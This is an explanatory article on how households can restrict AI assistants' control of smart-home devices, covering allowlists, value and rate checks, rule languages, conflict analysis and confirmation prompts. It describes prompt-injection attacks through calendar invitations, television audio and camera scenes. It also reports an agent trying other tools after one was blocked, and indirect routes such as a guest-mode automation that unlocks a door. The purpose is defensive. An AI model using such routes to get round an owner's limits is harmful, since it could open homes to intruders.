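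The researchers instead used Home Assistant's REST interface, a set of web addresses where programs can request readings, trigger actions and change the configuration. They wrote each of the agent's tools by hand, in effect replacing a list of devices with a list of functions. They gave the agent a temporary token that a user could revoke at any time from the hub's settings, and blocked its access to the part of the system that controls the operating system and network configuration.

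The agent turned lights on and off and wrote working automations. When the researchers asked it for information from the forbidden part of the system, it tried to get the information with its other tools as well, but failed. This is a good reason to keep every tool narrow, since an agent may keep trying after one tool blocks it, and a single broad tool might have let this one succeed.

Their arrangement suits an experiment better than a family home. The hub controlled dummy devices and some real ones, such as a smart light, and the researchers deliberately connected nothing critical. They don't report how many forbidden requests they tried. The token limits how long the agent has access, but an agent that can reach a lock can open it in a second. Revoking the token also doesn't remove anything the agent has already created. If the agent wrote an automation that unlocks the door at seven every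 morning, the hub would keep running it.

Assist is the better choice for a household that wants to control lights and heating by voice, because it can't do most of what the researchers needed. Someone who wants help with repairs or new automations could grant broader access for an afternoon, check what the assistant changed and then remove the access.

### Restrictions in Google Home, Alexa, Apple Home and Matter

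The commercial platforms also let an owner keep a device away from an assistant, but usually less precisely. In Google Home, the surest method is not to link the device or, if it comes through Home Assistant, not to expose it to Google Assistant. This has become more important since September 2026, when Google opened early access to its own MCP server. Punto Informatico's *Google Home* reports that agents such as Claude and OpenClaw can use the server to interact with devices and the home's event history, initially for US subscribers to a plan costing 20 dollars a month. A family that linked its lock to Google Home years ago, just to check it from a phone, may want to reconsider.

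Amazon's Alexa app lets users disable an individual device, so that Alexa can't control it but it stays paired. Apple Home's controls mainly limit people's access. Since iOS 18 (2024), an owner can give a guest access to chosen locks, garage doors and alarms during set hours. But an iPhone app that requests access to the home gets either all of it or none, so an AI app granted access this way would have access to the locks as well as the lights.

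Every Matter device stores its own access control list and, once set up, accepts only requests that an entry on the list permits. Each entry names the controllers it applies to and the privilege they have, such as "view", "operate" or "administer". It can cover the entire device or only one of its functions. A controller with only the "view" privilege on the front-door lock can read whether the door is locked but can't move the bolt. Locking and unlocking require the same privilege, so the list can't allow one and forbid the other.

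However, the lock can identify only the controller that sends a command. If Home Assistant is the controller, a tool call from Claude and a tap on the family's wall tablet arrive under the same identity, and the lock has to accept both or neither. To allow one and block the other at the lock, the household would have to give the assistant its own controller.

Each platform paired with a Matter device manages its own entries in the device's access control list, so the practical way to restrict access to a lock is to pair it with as few platforms as possible.

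### A list for the example household

The household wants to control the lamp and the heater by voice, lock up at night, and ask whether the garage is closed. It doesn't want the assistant to open either door. Its first list might look like this:

| Entity or script | Exposed to Assist? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Yes | Mistakes are easy to notice and reverse |
| Heater plug, switch | Yes | The family wants to turn the heater off from bed, though exposure also allows turning it on |
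| Heater plug, power meter | Yes | The assistant can read whether the heater is drawing current |
| Front-door lock | No | Exposure would allow unlocking |
| "Lock up" script | Yes | It locks the front door and has no input fields |
| Garage door | No | Exposure would allow opening and closing |
| Garage door sensor | Yes | It reports the door's position and accepts no commands |
| "Guest mode" switch | Yes | It makes the house comfortable for visitors |

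The assistant's control of the heater needs a further limit. The last row of the list gives the assistant access to the front door, although the other entries look cautious.

Guest mode is a virtual switch, which exists only in the hub's software. The owner created it to turn on the lamp and the heater when somebody comes to stay. Some months later, another member of the family hired a cleaner, and added an automation that unlocks the front door whenever guest mode turns on. Neither of them changed the assistant's list. One evening somebody says that a friend is coming to stay and asks the assistant to get the house ready:

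1. The model finds "Guest mode" in its prompt and calls the turn-on tool with that name.
2. The hub checks guest mode against the list, finds it there and turns it on.
3. The change triggers the cleaner's automation.
4. The automation sends an unlock command to the front door. The hub doesn't consult the assistant's list, because this command comes from the automation.
5. The hub tells the model that guest mode is on, and the model passes this on to the family.

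An assistant can make a tool call that unlocks a door without receiving any indication that it has done so. If the call doesn't mention a lock, a person reviewing it would probably approve it, and a search of the assistant's calls for the word "unlock" would find nothing.

The owner can find such routes by starting at the lock and working backwards. Home Assistant can show which automations, scripts and groups refer to an entity, although it can miss an automation that works out the entity's name while running. For each one that can unlock the door, the owner checks what triggers it, then what triggers that, until there is nothing left to trace or they reach something on the assistant's allowlist. In this example, guest mode is two steps back from the lock.

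Removing guest mode from the list would stop the assistant from opening the door this way, but the family would lose a useful command. It would be better to give the cleaner's automation a separate switch that isn't exposed to any assistant. The owner will have to repeat the search whenever someone adds an automation, since a new one could let the assistant open the door again without any change to the list.

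## Restricting actions, values and combinations

Once an entity is on the allowlist, the assistant can use every action the entity supports, with any value the device accepts. This is often too much access. Wrongly locking the front door is usually less serious than wrongly unlocking it. Setting a bedroom thermostat to 35 degrees instead of a comfortable 20 could be dangerous for a baby sleeping there.

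*A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026) recommends running low-risk actions automatically and requiring stricter authorisation the more an action could affect physical safety or privacy. It cites HearthNet, a system whose agent can act only while it holds a time-limited permission. Graduated authorisation requires software that examines each call, because the device's name doesn't show how risky the call is.

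### Checking a call step by step

Suppose the example household also has a thermostat that works in Celsius. An American guest says "set the heating to 72", and the model calls the set-temperature action with the number 72. A check in the hub could look like this:

```
check(call):
  rule = rules.find(call.entity, call.action)
  if rule is missing                       -> refuse: unknown action
  if rule.capability not in call.grants    -> refuse: not permitted
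  if call.value is not a number            -> refuse: wrong type
  if call.unit != rule.unit                -> refuse: wrong or missing unit
  if call.value not in rule.range          -> refuse: out of range
  if recent_calls(rule) >= rule.max_calls  -> refuse: too many calls
  if time_now not in rule.hours            -> refuse: wrong time of day
  if rule.condition(home_state) != true    -> refuse: condition not met
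  otherwise                                -> run the action
```

The guest's request to set the thermostat to 72 passes the first three checks because the thermostat has a set-temperature action, the assistant has permission to use it and 72 is a number. If the call includes "°F", the unit check rejects it. A more helpful check would convert the value to 22.2 °C and let the call proceed.

The unit test would not work in Home Assistant, because the action described in its *Set thermostat target temperature* takes a number without a unit. The thermostat's own entry in the hub determines the unit. Only the range test can then catch the mistake. According to Home Assistant's *Climate entity*, a thermostat accepts 7 to 35 °C by default, so the hub refuses 72.

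For room temperatures, a range check is a good way to catch confusion between Celsius and Fahrenheit. A range of about 7 to 35 °C is about 45 to 95 °F, and no number falls in both, so the check rejects a setting given in the wrong unit. It can miss the same mistake for an oven, which can reasonably run at 180 °C or 180 °F, because a range wide enough for normal cooking would accept 180 in either unit.

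Since August 2024, the hub itself has checked requested temperatures against the device's limits. Home Assistant's *Climate entity now validates temperature provided in action calls* (2024) explains that each integration previously had to do this. The integration still supplies the limits, and it has to convert them to the scale in use if the device supports both Celsius and Fahrenheit. If it reported Fahrenheit limits of 45 to 95 for a thermostat set to Celsius, the hub would reject 20°C and accept 72°C. In October 2024, the hub also began rejecting settings that a device doesn't support, as Home Assistant's *Additional validation in Climate set temperature* (2024) describes.

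A request for 35 passes, because 7 to 35 is the thermostat's range, not the family's. An owner who wants a maximum of 23 could write a script that takes a temperature, refuses anything higher and then sets the thermostat, and expose the script instead of the thermostat. The household's full set of rules might look like this:

| Action | Rule for the assistant |
|---|---|
| Thermostat: set temperature | 16 to 23 °C, at most four changes an hour |
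| Heater plug: turn on | 6 a.m. to 11 p.m., if somebody is home and the window is closed |
| Heater plug: turn off | Always allowed |
| Front door: lock | Always allowed |
| Front door: unlock | Never |
| Garage door: open or close | Never |

The heater has different rules for on and off because refusing a command can be riskier than carrying it out. If the same hourly limit covered both, an assistant that had switched the heater several times might be unable to switch it off. Rate limits also protect equipment. ESPHome's *Thermostat Climate Controller*, part of an open-source system for building home devices, can keep heating on or off for a minimum time, such as 300 seconds, to prevent rapid switching.

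### The same conditions in code and in a prompt

The last test in the pseudocode depends on the state of the home, so the rule has to specify which readings count and how old they may be. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill*, wrote such a rule for a front door that other software agents can ask to unlock. Their guard, Edge Skillguard, allows the request only if all of these conditions hold:

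- The home's main agent has given the sender permission to unlock this door, and that permission matches the current version of the home's records.
- A phone, camera or button has detected a resident.
- That reading is less than 30 seconds old.
- The home is not in vacation or lockdown mode.

The guard blocks a request if a reading is missing or has the wrong type. Zhan and colleagues ran it on a small computer that also hosted a Home Assistant hub, with five policies covering door locks, a siren and a camera. It blocked all 682 requests that broke a policy and allowed all 150 that complied. Each decision took about a millisecond. The requests went to a test inbox, so the experiment did not operate any real locks.

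They also gave the front-door conditions to language models in prose, along with a tool for reading the home's state. The models still unlocked the door in 25 per cent of the cases where they should have refused. With only a one-line instruction to confirm that the resident was home, they unlocked it in 91 per cent, slightly more than the 87 per cent with no rule. A separate model that only checked requests let through 18 per cent.

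The 25 per cent is an average of results ranging from 7 to 88 per cent, and many of the errors were near misses, such as a reading one or two seconds too old or "Phone" where the rule said "phone". When a value was plainly wrong, the Gemma and Qwen models never unlocked the door, but Llama 3.3 70B unlocked it in 6 per cent of cases and Mistral Small 24B in 81 per cent. These were compressed open models of the kind a household might run itself, and a leading commercial model would probably do better. Still, in 177 of the 183 wrongful unlocks the model had already read the state that should have stopped it, so more information would not have helped much.

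The models were much better at writing the rules in advance. They correctly turned 28 of 30 prose policies into code on the first attempt, and the other two after one error message. They also weakened a policy in all 12 trials when asked to make the door more convenient. A second program blocked all of these changes because it accepts stricter rules automatically but requires the owner's approval for looser ones.

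When Zhan and colleagues removed the two conditions about a resident's presence, the guard allowed all 24 requests in which the presence reading was old or missing. Even with every condition in place, a thief with a resident's stolen phone could pass the guard's checks.

### The Device Context Protocol experiment

Yang (2026), in *Device Context Protocol*, tested the earlier steps, from permission to range, on a smart lamp. Yang designed the protocol (DCP) for cheap devices with very little memory. Each device comes with a manifest, a file that lists its actions, the permission each one needs, and the type, unit and range of every value. A program on the host computer, called the Bridge, checks each call against the manifest before sending anything to the device.

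The lamp had three tools, which set its brightness, changed its text label and rebooted it. Yang gave five language models 60 prompts designed to produce bad calls, ten in each of six categories: out-of-range numbers, confused units, wrong types, unknown actions, actions beyond the caller's permission (capability escalation) and commands injected by an attacker. With three attempts at each prompt, the models produced 675 usable calls. Yang then passed these calls through DCP, plain MCP and OpenAPI, a standard for describing web services. The OpenAPI description included ranges, text patterns and permissions.

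The models made 138 calls to reboot the lamp without permission. DCP and OpenAPI blocked them all, and plain MCP blocked none. The perfect score is unsurprising, because the Bridge only has to check whether the caller has permission. The more informative result is how often the models made the call when prompted to. A hub that uses MCP can get the same protection by not offering the reboot tool, much as Home Assistant leaves out a lock that has not been exposed to the assistant.

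In the test of injected commands, DCP and OpenAPI each refused 125 of 160 calls, or 78 per cent, while plain MCP refused two. In most of these calls, the model had copied the attacker's text into the lamp's label. Only seven were attempts to reboot the lamp, and DCP refused them all. Its other refusals came from limits on a label's length and pattern. Yang added these limits for this test after an earlier run showed that DCP accepted every such label, so the 78 per cent partly reflects that fix.

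Refusal rates were lowest for numeric errors. DCP and OpenAPI refused 11 per cent of the calls in the out-of-range category and 6 per cent in the unit category, because the models had already corrected most of the numbers. When a prompt said "set it to 200", the models usually sent 100, and they converted "half" to 50. The percentages are shares of all calls, including the corrected ones, so they don't show what share of bad values the range check caught.

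Declaring a unit doesn't rule out mistakes. The manifest gives brightness in per cent, from 0 to 100. If a model sends 0.5 for half brightness, the call is in range and the lamp goes almost dark. Showing the model the unit in the manifest makes this less likely, but the Bridge can't check which unit the model used.

Plain MCP would also do better now if the server's author wrote the schema carefully. The changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026) says that since July 2026, tool schemas have been able to use any JSON Schema keyword, including those for minimum and maximum values and text patterns. The author still has to write the limits, and permissions have to come from elsewhere in the server.

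DCP's checks added almost no delay to a command and its reply, which took 15.6 milliseconds with or without them. But DCP has no rate limits and can't restrict a permission to particular values. It also can't treat "turn off every light and lock the front door" as a single operation, so the lights might go off while the door stays unlocked.

### Dry runs

DCP also lets software preview an action without performing it. The Bridge marks the message as a dry run, and a device that supports this returns the predicted result without changing its state. Yang recommends a dry run before actions that are hard to undo, such as unlocking a door.

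For the guest's heating request, a dry run might return "target would change from 20 to 72 °C". The model or a person could then detect the mistake even if the thermostat had no upper limit. But the model has to interpret the prediction correctly, and Yang's experiment didn't test how often that happens. The prediction can also go out of date, for example if a child walks under the garage door a few seconds after a dry run shows that it is clear to close.

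A dry run of a device covers only that device's own behaviour. For example, a dry run of the guest-mode switch would show that guest mode will turn on, but not that this will trigger the cleaner's automation, which unlocks the front door.

### When a permitted action is the wrong one

Suppose someone says the bedroom was cold last night, and the assistant turns on the bedroom heater at two in the afternoon. Nobody wanted the heater on, but the action passes every test because the heater's plug is on the allowlist, the hour is permitted, a resident is at home and the window is closed.

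The check receives only the model's call, not the person's words. Including those words wouldn't help much, because the check would need a language model to interpret them, and that model could make the same mistake.

The owner can tighten the rules after each incident, for example by allowing the heater to start only if a motion sensor has detected someone in the bedroom. But then the heater wouldn't start for someone who wants to warm the room before going to bed. Tightening the rules this way isn't worth the trouble for a lamp. For a heater, it may be better to accept some unwanted heating and limit its duration and temperature, so that a mistake wastes only a little electricity.

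### AgentSpec, a rule language for agents

A developer can write each of these checks directly into a tool, but as the number of tools grows the rules become hard to find and review. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, proposed a small language for keeping them in one place. Each AgentSpec rule names an event that triggers it, one or more conditions to check and a response. A rule for the example heater could look like this:

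```
rule @no_heating_with_window_open
trigger
    turn_on_heater
check
    window_open
enforce
    stop
end
```

AgentSpec runs inside the agent's software and intercepts its loop before an action, after the result comes back and when the agent finishes. When the model plans to turn on the heater, AgentSpec runs `window_open`, a short Python function that somebody has to write, and blocks the action if the function returns true. Instead of blocking the action, a rule can have AgentSpec ask the user, run another action such as closing the window, or send the problem back to the model. The last option is the weakest, since the model may repeat its mistake.

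An AgentSpec rule takes effect only when all its conditions are true. If a rule is meant to keep the heater off while a window is open, but the window sensor has a flat battery and the function that checks it returns false by default, the heater turns on. Edge Skillguard instead requires proof that the conditions for acting hold, so a missing reading blocks the action. An AgentSpec rule can have the same effect, but its writer has to remember to make the function return true when it has no reading.

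Wang and colleagues tested the language on a household-robot agent, using instructions that led to hazards such as fires, electric shocks and breakages. Without rules, the agent carried out 29 per cent of the fire-hazard instructions and 79 per cent of those that involved breaking or dropping things. With rules, it carried out none in any of the ten hazard categories. Checking the conditions took about a millisecond, while the agent's average task took nearly ten seconds.

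The rules reduced the agent's success on safe tasks from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. The zero result should also be treated with some caution, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of hazard that they then tested. A single rule against pouring liquid onto unsuitable objects covered 96 of the 250 cases. A real home would probably produce hazards that nobody had described.

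They also asked OpenAI's o1 model to write the rules. Its rules blocked only 71 per cent of the robot's unsafe actions, but 96 per cent of the actions they blocked were unsafe. One rule about candles failed to check whether the candle was lit. Another banned all pouring, which would also stop the robot watering a plant. Both mistakes are easy to spot in a short rule, so it makes sense to let a model draft rules if a person reads them before use.

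### Actions that are safe alone and unsafe together

Turning on a heater and opening a window are each usually harmless, but doing both wastes electricity, and the room may never get warm enough for the heater to turn off. Checking each call's range and permission separately doesn't catch this, because both calls pass.

Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan (2026), in *SHACR*, describe three ways in which automations can conflict:

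- Two rules give the same device opposite commands. For example, one turns on the air conditioning because the room is hot and another turns it off to save energy.
- One rule changes the room in a way that triggers another. A heater warms the room until a motorised window opens, the room cools and the heater starts again.
- A physical connection links the rules. An energy-saving rule turns off a smart plug at night, and the security camera is plugged into it.

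In the worst example, a robot vacuum crosses the hall and sets off a motion sensor. One rule treats the motion as evidence that somebody is home, and another unlocks the front door when somebody is home during the day. Each rule makes sense to the person who wrote it, but together they let the vacuum unlock the door of an empty apartment.

The connection between the vacuum and the sensor doesn't appear in the text of the rules, so comparing the rules won't find the problem. SHACR instead builds a map of the home that contains the devices, a link wherever one device physically affects another, and the trigger, condition and action of each rule. Software can then follow the links from the vacuum to the sensor, then to the record that somebody is home, and then to the lock. A language model explains the conflict and suggests a repair, which a person has to approve.

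In a test with 203 rules in 70 apartments, a language model that had only the rules scored an F1 of 0.59 at finding conflicts. Adding the map raised this to 0.79, and also adding worked examples raised it to 0.95. Without the map, similar examples barely helped. This is good evidence that the missing information about the home was a large part of the problem. But the apartments had only about three rules each, and a home with fifty would have many more possible paths. Somebody also has to record that the vacuum passes the sensor, or that path will be missing from the map.

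An analysis of stored rules also misses the assistant's one-off actions. If someone asks for heat while the window is open, there may be no automation to analyse. The hub has to check the window when the call arrives, which is why the heater's rule includes that condition.

That condition is checked only when a new call is made, so it has no effect if somebody opens the window by hand while the heater is already running. The household needs a second rule that turns the heater off when the window opens. Such a rule can conflict with limits meant to prevent bad settings. In the forum thread *Thermostat temperature range*, a user's automation tried to turn the thermostats down to 4 degrees whenever a window opened, but Home Assistant rejected the command because the accepted range was 7 to 35. Setting the target to 7 or turning the heating off would avoid the problem.

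Another way to find bad combinations is fuzzing, or running a system with many varied inputs and watching for failures. Li, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *From Ideal to Real*, fuzzed a simulated room with seven devices, including a heater, an air conditioner and a window, using outdoor weather recorded between 2018 and 2023. A language model played the resident and set the devices every 30 simulated minutes, while a program checked ten policies every minute.

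They wrote the policies in metric temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must be true over time. For example, the policy that the window must be closed when everyone is away looks like this:

□(HomeMode = Away → Window = Closed)

The square means "always", and the arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be too". The violation rate is the fraction of checks that fail.

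Without a language model, violations occurred for only four of the ten policies, which concerned heating a cold room, ventilating a humid one, and keeping temperature and humidity within limits. With a model acting as the resident, violations of all ten became more common. The policies on temperature, humidity and closing the window when away were among the most vulnerable. Violations without a model were more common in cold months, while those with a model were more common in hot weather, with another peak in January. Rules that work in a July test may therefore fail in winter.

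Li and colleagues attribute the increase to unpredictable human behaviour, but they didn't compare the models with real residents. The models were Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 13B, all from 2023 and far weaker than current ones. The prompt may also have confused them. It used 1 for a device that was on but 0 for a window that was open, and a sample answer gave the room temperature as 0 °C in one line and 16 °C in another. The results are probably better evidence of how weak models control a room than of how residents behave.

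None of the ten policies forbids heating with the window open. The closest one forbids running the heater and air conditioner at the same time. A simulated resident could leave the heater on beside an open window all day, and the checker would report a violation only if the room became too cold or some other policy was broken. Fuzzing can find unexpected ways to break a policy only if someone has already written that policy.

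### Why a "destructive" label is only a hint

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) annotations "read-only" and "destructive" don't restrict what a tool can do. The protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* tells application developers never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from a server they don't trust. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how developers could use a label they couldn't trust. The maintainers chose to call every annotation a hint and let each application's developers decide how much weight to give it.

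Even an accurate label is too coarse for a home, because it describes a whole tool, while the danger usually depends on the arguments passed to it. Home Assistant's turn-off tool has the same label whether it switches off a lamp or unlocks the front door, and a thermostat tool has the same label whether it is set to 20 degrees or 35. Home Assistant defines a destructive tool as one that can change or remove something that already exists, which covers both turning off a lamp and unlocking a door.

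The risk also depends on which other tools the assistant has, since a stranger's calendar invitation is more dangerous if the assistant can unlock the door. In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol maintainers listed five open proposals for new annotations or related features. Some of these would help an application recognise such combinations, but they would still be hints.

An application that uses only the label to decide when to ask the user for approval must ask either every time it uses Home Assistant's turn-off tool or never. A household that gets tired of approving changes to the lamp every evening may turn off these requests, which also removes them for the front door.

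## Confirmation by a person and commands from untrusted sources

An allowlist limits which actions the assistant can take, but not whose requests it can act on. If the heater's plug is on the list and the hour is permitted, the hub turns the heater on whether the request came from a resident, an email, a television or a sign held up to the doorbell camera.

Prompt injection attacks exploit the fact that a language model can mistake an outsider's text for the user's instruction. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this weakness to the single context that holds everything the model receives. Markers separate the parts of the context, but the model processes it all as one sequence.

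Limits on values stopped most injected calls in Yang's lamp experiment, but they wouldn't stop an injected call to turn on a permitted heater, because that call would stay within the limits.

### The Gemini finding of 2025

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used a calendar invitation to make Google's Gemini assistant operate home devices. They used only their own accounts.

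They rated each harm by combining its impact with its likelihood, using a method adapted from a car-security standard. Opening the windows was rated "critical", the highest level, and switching the boiler or the lights was rated "high". The windows reached "critical" because of their privacy score. The physical danger, such as a burglar climbing in, would have put them one level lower, at "very high". The likelihood score measures how easy an attack is, based on things like the skill and equipment it takes, so a rating of "very likely" doesn't mean that such attacks are common.

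Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google in February 2025. By June, Google had added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers trained to detect malicious instructions. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) also describes reminders to the model to stick to the user's task and notices that tell users when a defence has blocked something. According to Nassi and colleagues, these defences were either ineffective or not yet in place during their experiments.

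They estimated that good defences would reduce the risk from the windows to medium and from the boiler and lights to low. They assumed the defences they had proposed, which differ from Google's, and didn't repeat the attacks to check the estimate. Google has since written that indirect prompt injection, where the commands arrive in material the assistant reads, is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

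### Tracking the source and separating reading from acting

One defence is to record where each piece of text came from. Suppose a resident asks, "What's on today?" The software fetches the calendar and marks its contents as outside material. Once the model has read them, the software holds any device command in that conversation until a person approves it, since the command may have come from the calendar. This rule is easy to enforce in code but crude, because the software can't tell which text led to a command. If the resident then says "turn on the heater", the software holds that command too.

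Nassi and colleagues also suggest running a request twice, once with the outside material and once without it. If the model tries to use the heater only after reading the calendar, the software asks the user. A resident's own request for heat would go through, because the model would try to use the heater in both runs. The second run adds time and cost, and because models sometimes give different answers to identical input, the user would get some needless questions.

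A stricter approach separates reading from acting. One model, which has no tools, reads the calendar and can return only a date and a time. A second model controls the devices and never sees the calendar's text. A stranger's invitation could still make the heater start at the wrong hour, but a command in it to unlock the door wouldn't reach the second model. Home Assistant's AI tasks, which can't control devices, are a simple version of the first model.

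This works less well when outside text is meant to determine the action, as in "set the heating the way the landlord's email says". Wang and colleagues argue that many defences do well in tests because they suppress outside text and the test tasks rarely depend on it. When they tried eight defences on tasks that did, none was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Defences that restricted the agent's actions could cost up to three times as much to run, or refused so early that the agent became useless for complex tasks. Text filters were cheaper but gave weak protection against sophisticated attacks.

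A household can avoid much of this trouble because it rarely needs an email to control a heater and probably never needs one to open a door.

### Speech and images that resemble commands

Software can identify which tool fetched a calendar entry, but it has more difficulty identifying the source of speech, because a microphone picks up the resident, a guest and the television together. Gemini for Home has an optional setting, described in Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, that keeps the microphone listening for a few seconds after each answer so that users needn't repeat "Hey Google". During those seconds, the microphone can also pick up speech from the television. Google reported in June 2026 that Gemini had become better at ignoring background speech, but gave no figures.

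Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PromptShield Home*, tested whether AI models can tell real commands from things that look or sound like them. They staged and filmed 17 clips in a home setting with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. Each clip was paired with a possible action, such as turning off a light or sending an emergency alert, and the system had to take the action, block it or ask the user. In 14 clips the system was not supposed to act, for example because the command came from the television or a supposed fall was a yoga pose. The other three showed a real fall and two genuine commands. The table gives the results for six of the set-ups.

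| System | Wrong actions (of 14) | Right actions (of 3) | Asked the user (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple detectors for wake words, poses and written text | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Vision model | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Vision model with a transcript of the speech | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Audio-visual model | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Several specialist roles voting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A judge choosing between the vision and audio-visual models | 1 | 1 | 3 |

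The specialists blocked every action, which made them right in 82 per cent of clips, the same score as a system that never did anything. The audio-visual model asked the user in 82 to 100 per cent of clips, depending on the prompt. Its questions probably reflect instability more than caution, because when the researchers ran one version five times, its decision changed between runs in 16 of the 17 clips.

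No model-based system responded to the real fall. Zhang and colleagues count the detectors as responding, but they wrote down what each detector would do instead of running it, and assumed that it would never miss anything. They calculate that a perfect selector, choosing between the detectors and the vision model for each clip, would be right in 16 of 17 cases, but nobody has built that selector.

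Only three clips called for action, so the test can't give a reliable rate of missed commands. The models were also fairly small open ones, and a leading commercial model might do much better. Still, the results are a good reason not to rely solely on a model's classification of who spoke to protect a door. They also suggest that a fall sensor should be able to raise the alarm without confirmation from a model.

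### Automations started by a camera

In May 2026, Google began letting users set up automations triggered by events that Gemini recognises on camera. The user describes an event, such as "raccoon near trash bin" or "car door left open", then chooses which cameras to use and what should happen. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* points out that Gemini could already identify events such as a package being dropped. Now the events it identifies can also trigger actions on other devices.

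The resident approves a camera-triggered automation once, when creating it. It then runs whenever the model matches a scene to the description, without anyone giving a command. If the heater comes on when "someone arrives with shopping", a neighbour carrying bags past the camera might turn it on in an empty house. Someone who knows about the automation could do this deliberately.

Google tells users not to rely on the feature for "security and safety purposes", according to techyes' *Google home gemini ai camera automations*. It also restricts the available actions. Google's *Supported automation starters, conditions & actions* includes locking a smart lock but not unlocking one, and excludes locks that require a PIN. In *August Door lock automations*, a user, RandyJG, found the same restriction in the app. Google's list also includes opening a chicken coop but not a garage door.

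Turning on a plug is on the list, so a misread scene could start the heater. If the household shares its guest-mode switch with Google Home, a camera event could also unlock the front door. Turning on guest mode would trigger the cleaner's automation in Home Assistant, which unlocks the door, and Google Home cannot detect that the switch has this effect.

### What the platforms require before a door opens

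Google's requirements depend on the assistant and the lock. In 2025, a Google community specialist told ElPell, in *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, that Gemini doesn't support unlocking doors or opening garages. The specialist suggested using the Google Home app or switching back to the older Google Assistant. The lock maker Nuki says customers can't currently lock or unlock its products by voice through Google Home because of the switch to Gemini and a limitation on actions that need a PIN.

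This block seems to have failed for at least one garage door, which a user in the Home Assistant forum thread *"Alexa, Open Overhead Garage Door" w/o PIN* reports opening through Gemini without a PIN. The hub may not have marked the door as needing one. On the Homey hub, for instance, owners choose which devices to protect, according to Homey's *Enable PIN Protected Devices for Google Assistant*. A household should test whether its own doors open without a PIN, including from a guest's phone or a speaker near a window.

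A resident can unlock the door by tapping its tile in the Google Home app. A one-tap option stores the lock's passcode on the phone, so the resident needn't enter it each time. Since November 2026, Android phones have also been able to hold a digital key for compatible front doors, a feature announced in *From easier entry to smarter savings, here's what's new in Google Home* (Alexander, 2026). Both features make the phone the main credential, so its screen lock matters more.

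Amazon's Alexa asks for a spoken PIN to unlock a door. When Amazon introduced voice unlocking, Consumer Reports found that it was off by default and that the owner had to re-enter the account password to enable it. eufy's *How to unlock the Smart Lock R10 with Alexa or Google* describes the same four-digit PIN for a current lock. In homes with an Alarm.com security system, Alexa also requires the PIN to open the garage and disarm the alarm, according to *Alarm.com Skill Enable secure commands*.

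Alexa has stricter requirements for opening a garage door than for closing it. In *Alexa voice command to open garage not working GDO blaQ*, a Canadian user, PAUL_ZAMPERIN, could close the door by voice but not open it, and learned from a reply that opening needs a separate setting and a voice code. Routines may be a way around the code. Schlage (2023) confirms that Alexa routines can include unlocking, and there may be nobody present to give a code when a routine runs on a schedule.

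According to Home Security Guide's *Smart Lock Voice Commands Complete Guide*, unlocking through Siri requires Face ID or Touch ID. This is weak evidence, because the guide's description of Google's requirements conflicts with what lock makers report. If the guide is right about Apple, the biometric check is stronger than a spoken PIN because the person has to be at the phone.

Matter's door-lock specification lets a lock require a PIN with remote commands, but doesn't require every lock to do so. Unlock commands must also arrive within a short time window set by the sender, which stops a delayed command from opening the door much later. Neither rule guarantees that a person approved the command, because a controller that has stored the PIN can send it automatically.

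A PIN doesn't identify the person using it. Wyze, another lock maker, says that anyone can unlock its lock by speaking the PIN to a Google Home device. Guests can overhear the PIN, and a microphone can record it. If the PIN passes through a language model's context, text from an attacker might also get the model to use it later. The hub or the lock should therefore collect the PIN itself and never show it to the model.

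### What a request for approval should show

A person can't make a sensible decision about a message like "Allow the assistant to continue?" Google gives a better example from Gemini's calendar. When a user asks it to delete all of Saturday's events, Gemini lists the three events with their details before asking for confirmation. A request for the front door might read:

> Unlock the front door?
> The assistant made this request after reading a calendar invitation from an outside sender.
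> If nobody answers within 60 seconds, the door stays locked.

The confirmation prompt should take the device and action from the tool call, because the model's summary could be wrong or influenced by an attacker. The wording needs particular care in Home Assistant, where the call to unlock a door uses the turn-off tool. "Turn off front door" would be accurate but could easily mislead a tired resident, so the hub should translate the action into "unlock".

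The resident can use the source to judge whether the request makes sense. Someone who has just asked to open the door will expect a confirmation message, but someone who only asked about the day's appointments should be suspicious of one. The hub should take the source from its own records too.

An expiry time on the approval request prevents someone who finds the message an hour later from opening the door to an empty house. The approval should also cover only the call shown, and only once. If the model then changes "front door" to "garage door", the hub needs to request approval again.

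Confirmation should come through a different channel from the request. Otherwise, television audio that includes "unlock the front door" could also supply the spoken "yes". Sending the confirmation prompt to a resident's phone avoids this, provided the assistant can't operate the phone's screen and tap the button itself. Requiring a fingerprint or face scan for each approval would prevent that.

As a last resort, Nassi and colleagues also recommend a countdown with a cancel button, so that the action goes ahead unless the user stops it. Treating silence as consent is reasonable for a lamp but a poor choice for a lock, because the door would open if the resident was in the shower and missed the countdown. They also suggest telling users about every completed action and giving them a button to reverse it, such as one that closes the windows again. This limits how long a window stays open but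 can't undo a theft that happens in the meantime.

### How often to ask

The main objection to confirmation is that people stop reading the messages. A family that gives 40 commands a day and has to approve each one would see about 14,600 requests a year, nearly all of them harmless. After a few weeks, most people would probably press "yes" out of habit, including for the one request that came from a stranger's email. Others would look for a way around the check. The Home Assistant user with the garage door found Alexa's PIN step slow and used Gemini in the car instead, though that is only one person's experience.

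The usual response is to ask for confirmation only before actions that are hard to undo. If the assistant asks the same family for approval only before unlocking or opening a door, and they have it do so once a week, they see 52 requests a year, each unusual enough to be worth reading.

This is the better policy, but it has two weaknesses. First, some risky actions are frequent. A family that opens its garage by voice twice a day will get used to approving that too, and would do better with an ordinary remote control. Second, the policy lets many actions run without a person's approval. Nassi and colleagues rated unwanted control of the boiler and lights as a high risk, even though anyone can switch them back. For the heater, the limits on hours, occupancy and windows have to provide most of the protection.

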